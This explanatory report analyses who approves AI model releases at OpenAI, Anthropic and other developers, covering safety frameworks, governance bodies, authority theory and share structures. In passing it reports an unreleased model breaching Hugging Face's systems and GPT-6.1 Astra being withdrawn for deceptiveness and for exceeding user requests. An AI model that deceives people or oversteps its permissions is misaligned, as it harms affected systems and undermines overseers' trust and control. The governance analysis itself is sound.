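# Who Inside AI Companies Controls How Models Are Released and Used, and How We Know

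## What it means to control a deployment decision, and how an outsider could tell

Each time a company finishes building an AI model, it must decide whether to make it available, to whom, and with what limits. Its standing rules on these matters are its deployment policy, and its choice about a particular model, whether for customers or its own staff, is a release decision. OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude), Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI (now SpaceXAI) publish much of their rules, and each company mostly applies its rules to itself. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, objects that where no government can judge a model before release, the public has to rely on the good intentions of firms with strong commercial reasons to ship. How reassuring those intentions are depends on who inside the company decides.

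Who could have stopped the release of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched on 3 September 2026? According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), it was the company's first model at the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability, meaning that with the right tools and access it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and devise ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

*As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) sets out written arrangements that gave several parties a formal way to oppose the release. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a staff group that reviews a model's risks, could have advised against it. The chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone acting for him, could have refused approval. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a board-level committee, could have halted the release even if the model met the company's own safety thresholds. The nonprofit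 foundation that controls the company could, more slowly, have replaced the directors. It is much harder for an outsider to establish whose refusal would have held in practice than who had which rights.

### The people and their rules

Research leads run a model's training and are usually the first to learn what it can do. Product staff decide its form, price and release date, and represent the company's interest in the revenue it is expected to bring. Safety staff test for dangers and design safeguards. OpenAI described how it divides safety work in *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025): a preparedness team forecasts and measures dangerous capabilities, research teams work on keeping models reliable and consistent with human intent, and platform safety teams write the usage policies, monitor how people use the models and act against violators.

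Policy staff deal with governments and help write the company's public commitments. Lawyers check a release against statutes and contracts, and they may also have a say over the rules themselves. For example, OpenAI's legal department runs the process for changing its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European law. The chief executive weighs all this advice, and the board oversees the chief executive. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) elects a majority of the board, and its trustees have no financial stake in the company.

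These people work with two main kinds of written rule. A usage policy is a company's published rules for what customers may do with a model. A safety framework is its published procedure for testing models for severe risks and deciding what safeguards they need. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with a safety framework.

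Either kind of rule may contain a red line, a use or release that the company says it will not allow. The nearest thing to a red line in a safety framework is a condition for halting deployment. METR found such conditions in nine of the twelve frameworks, all but those of Magic, Cohere and NVIDIA.

A risk can move from one kind of rule to the other. In the April 2025 version of its safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI dropped persuasion from the risks it tracks and left it to other measures, including a ban on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying. Persuasion had been reviewed by SAG before a launch, and it became largely the responsibility of the staff who enforce the rules for customers afterwards.

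### Five powers

Control over deployment is easier to trace when divided into five powers: setting a rule, applying it to a case, overriding it, rewriting it, and appointing or removing the people who do any of these. One person may hold several of these powers. The Preparedness Framework serves as the example throughout.

Whoever sets a rule decides in advance what counts as too dangerous. In the 2025 text, OpenAI committed to halting further development of any model at the Critical level until it had specified safeguards adequate to that level. Applying such a rule requires judging how capable the model is and whether its safeguards suffice. SAG reviews the evidence on both questions and makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a designee then makes the final decision on whether to launch. The judgment about capability can matter as much as the one about safeguards, because the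 rule doesn't apply to a model judged to fall just short of the threshold.

An override is a decision to go ahead despite a rule or an internal recommendation, or to make an exception to one. OpenAI's chief executive can override SAG, whose findings are advisory. OpenAI added that the group cannot "filibuster", meaning that leadership may decide without its participation. The board may reverse the chief executive's decisions.

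SAG reviews changes to the framework, which then go through the same procedure, so the chief executive makes the final decision unless the board steps in. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework after Astra had neared the Critical threshold for cyber capability. The company had announced in 2025 that it expected to update the text before any model got that far, so the rewrite broke no promise, but OpenAI already had the model that would have to meet the new standard. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026), dated two days before the launch, confirmed the Critical rating and the need for stronger safeguards before release.

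People can also influence deployment decisions by choosing who makes them. OpenAI's leadership appoints the members of SAG, for one-year terms, and its chair. The foundation appoints and removes the company's directors, who can dismiss the chief executive, as the board did with Altman for four days in November 2023. At Anthropic, according to Stokel-Walker, the LTBT can appoint and remove four of the seven directors, while the founders' votes control the choice of the other three. Kevin Frazier, a law professor whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, had seen nothing in the company's share prospectus that explicitly required management to defer to the board on releasing a dangerous model. The right to choose directors is therefore not the same as the right to approve a launch.

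Any of these powers can substitute for another. A chief executive who would rather not overrule a safety group on the record can change the threshold before a case arises, or let a member's term lapse. Anyone can spot a changed threshold by comparing published versions of the framework. Outsiders can see only part of a staff change, and insiders may dispute its significance. An override may leave no record outside the company's own files. Counting only known overrides therefore tends to understate the chief executive's influence.

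### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) gave economists the standard terms for the difference between having the right to make a decision and controlling it. Formal authority is the right to decide, which may come from a contract, a charter or the law, while real authority is effective control over the decision. Aghion and Tirole attribute the difference to information. A superior can always overrule a subordinate, but she will hold back if he knows much more than she does and their aims are not too far apart, because she might choose something worse. The subordinate then has real authority without formal authority.

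Their model makes this exact. In one of their examples, a board has the right to choose one of several projects or none, and management examines the projects and proposes one. At first, neither side can tell the projects apart. The board investigates and learns everything about them with probability E; otherwise it learns nothing. Management does the same with probability e. So with probability E, the board picks the project it likes best, whatever management wants. With probability (1 − E)e, only management is informed, so it proposes its own favourite and the board approves it. With probability (1 − E)(1 − e), neither side is informed and no project goes ahead.

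Suppose a part-time board fully understands one case in ten (E = 0.1) and a full-time management fully understands nine in ten (e = 0.9). Management effectively decides when it understands the case and the board does not, which happens with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The board decides in 10% of cases, and in the remaining 9% neither understands the case and there is no project. The figures are illustrative, but the imbalance does not depend on any weakness in the board's rights, since the board holds all the formal authority in every case.

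What determines E? Let B be the board's gain from its own favourite project, and let α, a number above 0 and no greater than 1, be the fraction of that gain it can expect from management's favourite. The board's expected payoff is

EB + (1 − E)eαB,

less the cost of its investigation. It pays the board to investigate harder when more is at stake (high B) and when its aims and management's diverge (low α). Management's effort moves the other way. Its work earns it a say only in the share 1 − E of cases where the board does not know better, so the more management expects the board to look into things, the less it will find out for itself. If the board raised E to 0.5 and e stayed at 0.9, management's share of effective decisions would fall to 0.45; since e would drop as well, the true figure would be lower. The price of tighter control is a management that brings less to the table.

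The model rests on strong assumptions. Each side learns either everything about the projects or nothing. Nobody can describe the projects in a contract beforehand. Management does not respond to bonuses, and at least one project is so bad that an uninformed party would rather do nothing than choose at random. The most important assumption for AI is that the board benefits, on average, from the project management prefers, which is why an uninformed board approves it.

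In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole consider a case in which one of the projects under serious consideration would cause the board a loss, and management can prove which one. A board that doesn't know which project is harmful can withhold approval until management produces evidence that rules it out, so the board's formal authority has some force even though it has investigated nothing itself. A dangerous release fits this case well, which is a good argument for tying approval to test results that the board, or somebody it trusts, can check.

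AI companies fit the model less well in two ways. First, the board in the model investigates for itself, whereas company leadership briefs OpenAI's SSC on the safety evaluations for major releases, as OpenAI explained when it made the committee independent. What the committee knows therefore depends partly on what management passes on. Aghion and Tirole did examine communication, and found that a subordinate whose aims differ enough from his superior's does better to withhold information, because she might use it to overrule him. Second, nothing happens in the model if neither side is informed, but a company with a scheduled launch may well go ahead anyway, and a safety group without the power to delay it cannot hold it up merely by being undecided.

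Haste also shifts real authority to subordinates. Aghion and Tirole show that a superior will investigate a product with a short commercial life briefly or not at all, because each week of checking leaves less time for the product to earn money. Frontier models have very short lives. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, one or two months after its predecessor. Overload has the same effect as haste, because a superior with many matters to supervise learns less about each. The effect of adding superiors is less clear. Refusal is more likely when several bodies each have a veto, but a subordinate may also play them off against one another.

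### What a launch can reveal

Real authority stays invisible as long as everybody agrees. Suppose the safety staff, the product staff and the chief executive all want to release a model. The model goes out if the safety staff hold a veto, and it goes out if they merely advise. Fifty launches of this kind would leave an outsider exactly as uncertain as before about who would win a dispute. (Strictly, this requires agreement to be equally common under both arrangements. It may not be, since people who expect to lose stop objecting.)

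Disputes are informative, but some outcomes are far more informative than others. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an outsider thinks it equally likely that a company's safety staff hold a real veto or that the chief executive decides. The safety staff object to a launch. If they hold a veto, the company stops the launch 95% of the time, since vetoes occasionally fail. If the chief executive decides, the company still stops it 40% of the time, because chief executives often find the objection persuasive or fear the consequences of ignoring it.

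If the company stops the launch, the chance that the staff hold a veto becomes

(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.40) = 0.475 / 0.675,

or about 70%. If the launch goes ahead over the objection, the chance becomes

(0.5 × 0.05) / (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.60) = 0.025 / 0.325,

or about 8%. A stopped launch moves the outsider from 50% to 70%; a single override moves the same outsider almost all the way to the opposite conclusion. The difference arises because a chief executive with full control will often stop a launch anyway, whereas staff with a working veto will rarely see one proceed against their wishes.

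Three consecutive stopped launches would raise the chance that the safety staff have a veto to about 93%, if the cases are independent and the rules haven't changed. One launch over their objection after that would lower it to 53%. Each event is weaker evidence if the chief executive is cautious. If he or she heeds objections 80% of the time, a stopped launch raises the chance of a veto only to 54%, and a launch over objection lowers it to 20%. When a chief executive usually agrees with the safety staff, outsiders can't easily tell from either kind of event whether the staff have a veto, and they can infer little from the company's record about how it would behave under a successor.

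OpenAI's decision in late September 2026 to scrap GPT-6.1 Astra is ambiguous in this way. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, publicly attributed it to the model's deceptiveness and its readiness to go beyond what users had asked. Her department may have prevailed, but Altman might equally have read the same results and reached the same view, with nobody needing a veto. Jackson expected some people to dismiss the announcement as a way of stirring up interest in the model, but thought the suspicion weak, partly because investors had been reacting badly to news of safety problems.

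The public also sees a biased sample of these decisions. A company can take credit for cancelling a launch on safety grounds, but it has every reason to keep quiet about overriding its safety staff. Overrides are therefore less likely to become public, even though they are more informative.

Aghion and Tirole suggested a few ways to measure real authority. Researchers can question the people involved, examine whom past decisions benefited, find out who gets courted inside the organisation, and read what courts have concluded about who was in charge. They can also count how often superiors overrule subordinates, but they must then correct for self-censorship, because people do not make proposals they expect to be rejected. In an AI company, a lack of recorded conflict may mean that safety staff have no power and have stopped raising objections, or that product staff face a strong veto and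 never propose the launch that would provoke it.

A board may rarely overrule management even if it does so whenever it knows better. Suppose that the board in the earlier example, with E = 0.1, and its management, with e = 0.9, prefer the same project 70% of the time. The board overrules a proposal only when both sides are informed and they differ, so the probability is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.3, or 2.7%. The chance of no reversals in twenty proposals is about 58%. Such a run does not prove that the board is captive, but it also gives an outsider no reason to think the board is vigilant.

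Companies have to disclose little that would fill these gaps. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, made this point to Stokel-Walker about judging how well any such company governs itself. The accounts that do emerge often conflict. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team the month before, and OpenAI replied that the team still existed. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) followed the dispute. Former insiders who talk to reporters may have lost an argument, and spokespeople have an interest in continuity. Neither motive makes an account false, but each biases it predictably. Other kinds of evidence are also predictably biased.

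| Kind of evidence | What it can show | Usual bias |
|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks and usage policies | Who has formal authority to set and apply rules | Companies write them for regulators and customers; informal exceptions stay out |
| Charters, share rights, trust terms, regulators' conditions | Who can appoint or remove directors, and who may lawfully halt a release | A right that nobody has ever used looks as strong as one in regular use |
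| Version histories | Which limits the company rewrote, and when | They preserve the official reason and omit the argument behind it |
| Sworn testimony and court records | How named people acted in one dispute | Lawsuits arise from breakdowns; witnesses defend their own part |
| Contested launches | Who prevailed after an objection | Companies announce cancellations and keep overrides quiet |
| Contract disputes | Which red lines a company keeps when a large customer pushes | Both sides are bargaining in public, over unusually high stakes |
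| Leaks and press reports | Everyday choices by product, legal and policy staff | Sources choose what to pass on, and many of them lost the argument |
| Outside reviews and dissenting employees | Whether practice matches the company's account of it | The company controls reviewers' access; dissenters see only part of the process |

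## What the written safety frameworks say about who approves a release

OpenAI's chief executive approves deployments one at a time, and the company's published approval process does not require a board vote before a launch. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), who is responsible for compliance with the company's safety framework, approve a periodic report on the risks of its models and base their release plans on it. Anthropic's board and trust must also approve the report in one unusual case.

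OpenAI still appears to use the second version of its Preparedness Framework, dated 15 April 2025. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), or RSP, reached version 3.4 on 8 July 2026. That was the fifth version in under five months, so details may have changed since.

### OpenAI: from test scores to a launch

OpenAI applies the procedure to any new or changed deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a danger threshold that existing safeguards do not already address. It covers every frontier model meant for outside customers, any agent for staff use only that substantially extends what the company's systems can do, and any major change to an existing model, such as letting customers train it further on their own data. SAG makes the final decision when coverage is unclear. It also approves threat models, the written accounts of how a given capability could lead to severe harm.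 These are two of the few matters on which the group does more than advise.

Staff then run automated tests, each with a warning score fixed in advance, and send SAG the results in a Capabilities Report. If the model stays below the warning scores, SAG may conclude that no further action is needed. Scores above them are not conclusive, because SAG also weighs how good the tests were and whatever else it knows about the model. It can ask for a "deep dive", which might include attacks on the model by human experts, laboratory studies or an outside assessment.

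A model that reaches the "High" threshold, which means it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, needs adequate safeguards before release. Staff write a Safeguards Report that covers how harm could occur, the protection against each route, how well the protections performed, and the remaining risk. SAG can recommend deployment, request more testing, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose other conditions. It also considers comparable models that other companies have released. OpenAI asks the group to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible", which encourages it to attach conditions to a launch rather than oppose it.

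The chief executive or a designee then decides whether to launch, accepts any remaining risk on the company's behalf, and provides the staff and money for safeguards. The framework does not require OpenAI to disclose who made the decision on a particular launch. A head of product and a head of safety would probably weigh the same recommendation differently, and outsiders could not tell from the rules which of them had decided.

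SAG's recommendation may also hide disagreement within the group, because its chair makes any final decision the group needs. OpenAI promises to document SAG's decisions and reasoning, and employees may request a summary of the test results and of the recommendation, except where the material is highly sensitive. For major deployments, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of testing, the results and its own reasons for going ahead, with redactions where it thinks them necessary, but it does not promise to publish SAG's recommendation. If SAG were overruled, the only people to find out might therefore be employees who asked for the summary.

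The SSC comes last. Under the framework, it has "visibility into processes", can review decisions, and can demand reports from leadership. The board can reverse a decision and order a different course. The committee's power to hold up a release comes from outside the framework. In September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation described the committee's remit as safety and security practices across all of OpenAI, including the commercial company. Zico Kolter chairs the committee, and the foundation announced that Paul Christiano, who had evaluated frontier models for the US government, would join. His experience should make the committee better at questioning management's briefings.

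### The unfinished rewrite

OpenAI announced the rewrite on 18 August 2026. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published the same day, the company linked the rewrite to Astra's progress towards the Critical level and to an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Another unreleased OpenAI model had breached Hugging Face's systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

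OpenAI introduced some new rules before the new text of its framework was in place. According to Constantin, it now requires a form of continuous monitoring when it trains its more capable models by reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). The monitoring is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity, and it adds about 20% to the computing required. The model that broke into Hugging Face had run without it because the company had underestimated what the model could do, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki. OpenAI also paused training for about two weeks and put its largest run on hold. Measures like these constrain research staff at least as tightly as a published threshold does, and OpenAI can introduce or relax them without amending the framework.

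OpenAI does not seem to have published a successor to the April 2025 version of its framework by early December 2026, although it had expected to update the text before any model became Critical. Instead, it set out the safeguards it required for Astra in the announcement that confirmed the model's rating. The rule on halting development at the Critical level does not specify where OpenAI must set out its safeguards, so the announcement may satisfy it. But this leaves the standard for the most dangerous class of model in a launch announcement, which the framework's amendment procedure does not cover.

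OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement-learning run. OpenAI added that it was working on a framework to codify such practices, which may or may not be the promised successor. If the company adopts the idea, its approval process would cover the decision to continue training a model as well as the decision to release it.

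### The document OpenAI wrote for regulators

By then OpenAI already had a second framework, the Frontier Governance Framework, which it published on 28 May. OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach and said the new document applies the relevant parts of it to legal requirements in California and the European Union.

OpenAI's newer document covers much smaller harms than its Preparedness Framework does. The Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The newer document covers a model's material contribution to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. An AI-assisted attack that killed 60 people would therefore meet the regulatory definition but not the company's own. The newer document also covers harmful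 manipulation, such as interference in elections, although OpenAI calls its approach to that risk exploratory and expects monitoring after release to be more useful than testing before it.

The Frontier Governance Framework adds little about who approves a release. OpenAI commits to not deploying a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable. For any other model, it commits to writing down why it considers the risk acceptable, drawing on SAG's recommendation. The justification must include foreseeable conditions under which it would no longer hold. The company refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for the decision itself.

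OpenAI OpCo LLC, an American company, is responsible for compliance with the Californian law. OpenAI Ireland Limited provides the models in the EU, and its directors "exercise systemic risk oversight" there. OpenAI does not explain whether this oversight includes a right to keep a model out of the EU. The Irish directors might have that right anyway because their company legally supplies the model, but a subsidiary's directors would need unusual independence to use it against the parent company.

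OpenAI is more specific about who may propose changes to this document: SAG, the heads of safety systems and preparedness, the chief information security officer, the chief compliance officer, the general counsel, or executive leadership. The legal department runs the process and determines which updates the document needs, so lawyers have a stronger written role here than in the Preparedness Framework. Material changes then go to the SSC and the Irish board "for oversight", and OpenAI publishes them with its reasons within 30 days. OpenAI doesn't name an approver, although the passage is headed "Update and approval process".

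### Anthropic: approving a report

Anthropic publishes its central document, the Risk Report, every three to six months. Each report covers all of the company's publicly available models. It also covers models used internally that pose significantly greater risks, of certain kinds, than those in earlier reports, including any that Anthropic is using for large-scale, fully autonomous research. The report must explain whether the models' benefits justify their risks, and why.

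Under Anthropic's framework, specialists inside the company assess the risks and draft a report. Other staff look for gaps and weak methods, and trusted outsiders usually comment too. The draft and comments then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who "make the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any plans for development or deployment that depend on it. They share the report, the internal feedback and their decisions with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust only after approving the report, so directors and trustees ordinarily learn of a decision that management has already made.

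The RSO also proposes changes to the policy and oversees how the company carries it out, including whether it has enough resources. The RSO approves relevant decisions to develop or deploy models, reviews major contracts for consistency with the RSP, handles reports of violations, and makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". SAG has no comparable right to approve a launch. On paper, the RSO has the strongest position that either company gives anyone below the chief executive.

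It is unclear how much power the RSO has in a dispute, because Anthropic has not specified what happens if the chief executive and the RSO disagree. The most natural reading is that both must approve, which would give each a veto. But the RSO is an employee, and the policy does not make clear who appoints or dismisses them. If the chief executive does, he could get around a veto by replacing the RSO.

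Publishing reports on a schedule also leaves gaps in coverage. Each Risk Report describes Anthropic's models as of a date up to 30 days before publication. If Anthropic releases a model the day after that date and publishes its next report six months after the current one, the model could be on sale for about seven months before a Risk Report covers it. Anthropic partly closes this gap by promising a separate analysis whenever it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose main risks it has already analysed in public. But the five-step approval procedure applies to Risk Reports. For a release between reports, the written safeguard is the RSO's duty to approve relevant decisions.

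Anthropic gives its staff some means of checking this process. At least 200 employees must receive the complete report. Until July 2026, everyone with regular clearance was entitled to it; they now receive a version with minimal redactions. Employees can report suspected violations anonymously, to the RSO or to at least one executive who does not report to the RSO. Complaints about the RSO must go to at least one director. The board receives quarterly updates on all such complaints, and prompt notice of any that proves well founded and involves a material safety risk.

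### When Anthropic's board and trust must approve

The exception is when Anthropic relies on a "marginal risk analysis", in which it argues that its own models add relatively little danger because other companies' models pose similar dangers anyway. If such an argument "plays a major role" in a decision to move forward, the board and the LTBT must both explicitly approve the Risk Report. The policy gives the trustees a veto over a decision to move forward only in this case.

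Version 3.4 requires approval by the board and trust only when marginal risk plays a *major* role in the decision. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary from a research organisation that studies AI governance, describes the condition more broadly, as a decision based "partly" on marginal risk. Under version 3.4, if Anthropic relies partly on marginal risk and also considers the risk across the industry to be high, it must add material to the report, such as an account of what rivals can do and how that affected its reasoning. The board and trust are therefore told about, but don't have to approve, some decisions in which the comparison with rivals helps to justify going ahead.

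Suppose an Anthropic model would give a well-funded team serious help towards a new biological weapon, and a competitor already sells one as capable. Who must approve the release would depend on how Anthropic justified it in its report. If Anthropic argued that its safeguards make misuse unlikely and mentioned the competitor only in passing, the chief executive and the RSO could approve the report themselves. If it argued mainly that withholding its model would achieve little while the competitor's was on sale, the board and trust would have to agree. The chief executive and the RSO approve the argument in the report, and the RSO makes the first judgement about whether the competitor's model plays a "major" role in it. Directors and trustees who receive the report afterwards can object that management should have asked them, but only once management has already decided.

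The test has mattered more since the February 2026 rewrite, because Anthropic dropped its commitment to hold back a model regardless of what its competitors do. More now depends on the people who judge whether an argument for proceeding is good enough.

### The trust's power over outside review

In version 3.2, which took effect on 29 April 2026, Anthropic (2026) gave the trust the power to request an external review of a Risk Report and to approve the company's choice of reviewers. It also made briefings for the trust a formal requirement. These powers address the information problem that Aghion and Tirole identified, because a part-time body that can commission its own expert assessment need not rely on management's account.

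Unless the trust requests an outside review, Anthropic must obtain one only when a report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version omits information that an outside researcher would need to judge the risk. The RSO, the chief executive, the board and the trust can each make the judgement about omissions. The threshold for "highly capable" is very high. A model meets it if it could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or if the automation of AI research has plausibly helped to double the pace of progress. Below that level, a review happens only if the company chooses to have one or the trust requests it.

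The reviewing organisation must not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and its reviewers must not have close personal ties to anyone there. Anthropic also wants reviewers whose income and reputation do not depend entirely on companies like itself. Reviewers see almost everything and must protect confidential information, but they may otherwise publish what they like, including criticism of how the company treated them. However, a review that the trust requests may be private.

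For now, the timetable makes an outside review more likely to influence the next release than to stop the current one. Anthropic sends the report to reviewers within a week of submitting it to the board and trust, and asks them to comment publicly within 30 days, so their comments could arrive 37 days after the trustees first see the report. The chief executive and the RSO will ordinarily have approved it before the trustees see it. Anthropic hopes to complete reviews before the board and trust consider a report, and may require this later.

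The trust has less power over amendments to Anthropic's RSP. The chief executive and the RSO propose changes, and the board approves them "in consultation with the LTBT". Trustees can block a Risk Report that relies heavily on what competitors are doing, but the policy gives them no vote on an amendment that would remove that right. Their influence would have to come through the directors they elect. Anthropic's management still needs the board's agreement to change its framework, whereas OpenAI's chief executive can approve a change unless the board intervenes.

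For AI that can automate research, Anthropic recommends controls to stop insiders, "up to and including the company's CEO", from getting round internal usage rules. This is one of its recommendations for the whole industry, which it explicitly declines to adopt on its own.

### Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI

The other large developers described their approval chains more briefly in the frameworks they published in 2025, and later versions may give the decision to someone else. Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework of February 2025 (unrelated to OpenAI's document of the same name) was among the clearer ones. It gave the final decision on deployment to the executive officers responsible for the company's AI governance programme, or their delegates, who received the test results and a recommendation. The chief responsible AI officer reviewed changes to the framework before the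 company adopted them.

Amazon's framework from the same month required the team that tests models to report any dangerous result to the senior vice-president in charge of model development, the chief security officer and legal counsel. Senior leadership would then approve the safeguards and decide whether to launch. So the warning would go first to the executive whose team had built the model and to two officers who had less stake in the launch.

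Google DeepMind required an appropriate corporate governance body to find the safety case adequate before the general release of any model that had reached one of the company's critical levels. In February 2025 it gave examples, including its AGI Safety Council and its Responsibility and Safety Council, but did not say which body would make a given decision. Meta left approval to a leadership team but did not identify its members. In August 2025, xAI planned to designate "risk owners" for particular dangers but named no person or body to approve a release.

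| Company and text | Who recommends | Who decides | Who else can stop it | Who can amend the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | SAG | Chief executive or a designee | The board, by reversing the decision | Chief executive or a designee, after SAG's review |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | SAG, with outside experts where appropriate | As in the Preparedness Framework | SSC and Irish board oversee; no stated veto | Several officers propose and the legal department runs the process; no approver named |
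| Anthropic, RSP 3.4, ordinary case | Internal specialists draft; staff comment | Chief executive and RSO | Nobody named; board and trust hear afterwards | Chief executive and RSO propose; board approves after consulting the trust |
| Anthropic, RSP 3.4, where comparison with rivals plays a major role | As above | Chief executive and RSO, then board and LTBT | Board or trust, by withholding approval | As above |
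| Microsoft (February 2025) | Staff who assess the model | Executive officers for AI governance, or delegates | Nobody named | Chief responsible AI officer reviews changes |
| Amazon (February 2025) | Evaluation team reports dangerous results | Senior leadership | Nobody named | Nobody named |
| Google DeepMind (2025) | Nobody named | An "appropriate" governance body | Nobody named | Nobody named |
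| Meta (February 2025) | Research and product teams, with reviewers | An unnamed leadership team | Nobody named | Nobody named |
| xAI (August 2025) | Nobody named | Nobody named | Nobody named | Nobody named |

A blank in the table means that the company has not publicly committed to any particular person or body, and can move the decision without anyone outside noticing. Someone inside the company may still hold the power. Google, for example, certainly has executives who can stop a launch.

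### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) has required large developers since January 2026 to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company reviews its risk assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model, and the internal governance practices that ensure staff carry out these processes. The law does not require a developer to name an individual, so it can comply by describing committees and job titles.

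The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is more demanding about roles. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A signatory must assign responsibility for overseeing how it handles the gravest risks, managing those risks, supporting and monitoring that work, and providing assurance that the arrangements are adequate. The standard way to comply is to give oversight to a board committee or an independent body, and monitoring to a senior executive who does not also run the business activities that create the risk, which rules out a head of product. Signing is voluntary. Meta declined in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

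The public may never see who holds these roles, though regulators may have a fuller account. Signatories give their full framework to the EU's AI Office and need to publish only a summary. OpenAI describes its Frontier Governance Framework as such a summary. It identifies the Irish board as the overseer for EU purposes but not the executives who manage or monitor the risks. Anthropic likewise addresses statutory requirements in compliance documents separate from the RSP.

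Keeping two sets of documents also creates legal uncertainty. Under SB 53, California's attorney general can seek penalties from a developer that breaks its published framework. OpenAI has designated the newer Frontier Governance Framework as its framework under that law, but that document only refers to the Preparedness Framework, whose appendix contains the approval chain. Whether a launch that skipped SAG would break the law could depend on how much legal force that reference carries.

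### What falls outside the frameworks

Most everyday decisions about use don't go through these approval chains. A chatbot that feeds a user's delusions, or a contract that permits surveillance, can do grave harm without approaching OpenAI's threshold of thousands of casualties. OpenAI (2025) leaves usage policies to its platform safety teams, and Anthropic treats its usage policy as separate from the RSP. The RSO reviews major contracts against the RSP, which deals with catastrophic risk, so the review would not necessarily catch a contract that conflicted with a rule on surveillance.

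For the decisions they cover, the documents establish who may decide, but they contain almost no evidence of how the people involved behave. One exception is a review that Anthropic published in October 2024, after a year under its first policy. The company had completed one round of tests three days late. Staff had also replaced some of the specified test tasks, although one reading of the policy would have required a formal amendment first. Anthropic judged that these and two other lapses posed minimal risk, and its new policy extended the interval between tests from three months to six. The lapses were small, but they show that the staff who ran the tests decided what the rule meant in practice before the people with the formal right to change it had done so.

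Anthropic now commissions an outside review of its compliance with its Responsible Scaling Policy about once a year. The review is designed to cover "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could confirm that the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer had both approved every Risk Report and still not know whether the officer could have refused.

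## Who has legal power over the decision-makers: charters, shares, trusts and regulators' conditions

Whether Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer could really refuse a launch depends partly on who can dismiss the officer and, one level up, who can dismiss the chief executive. Corporate law, rather than the safety frameworks, determines who holds these powers, and at OpenAI so do conditions that two states attached to the company's 2025 restructuring.

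Both companies are public benefit corporations formed in Delaware, so their directors must pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. In a Delaware company, shareholders elect the directors. The directors appoint the chief executive, who runs the business day to day, and they may overrule him. Shareholders cannot normally order a company to release a product or hold it back, so their influence over a launch depends on whom they can put on the board.

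### Anthropic's five kinds of share

Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026 and had to describe its control arrangements to do so. The main source is its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the draft prospectus it filed on 26 October. The prospectus sets out five classes of common stock, three of which carry votes but no claim on profits.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Claim on profits |
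|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and other shareholders | General matters, at one vote a share; 49.9% of the total between them | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | General matters, with 50.1% of the total | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Electing and removing a majority of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
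| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |

The trust elects four of the board's seven members with its Class T share. A general vote fills the other three seats, and the founders hold 50.1% of that vote. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports the same division from the final prospectus. The founders have no vote on the trust's four seats, so their majority does not give them control of the board.

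The founders have more than 50.1% of the general vote because they also own ordinary shares. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, puts each founder's holding at about 240 million Class A shares, or 1.68 billion for all seven. He also reports that 846.8 million shares made up about 5% of the company, which implies a total of about 17 billion. Roughly a third of these belong to Amazon, Google and Anthropic's own charitable fund, and have no vote. The founders therefore hold about 15% of the remaining shares, which gives them 15% of the other 49.9% of the general vote, or a little over 7%. If they voted together, they would have about 57% in total. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their stake, but this would not affect the Class F share, which new share issues cannot dilute either.

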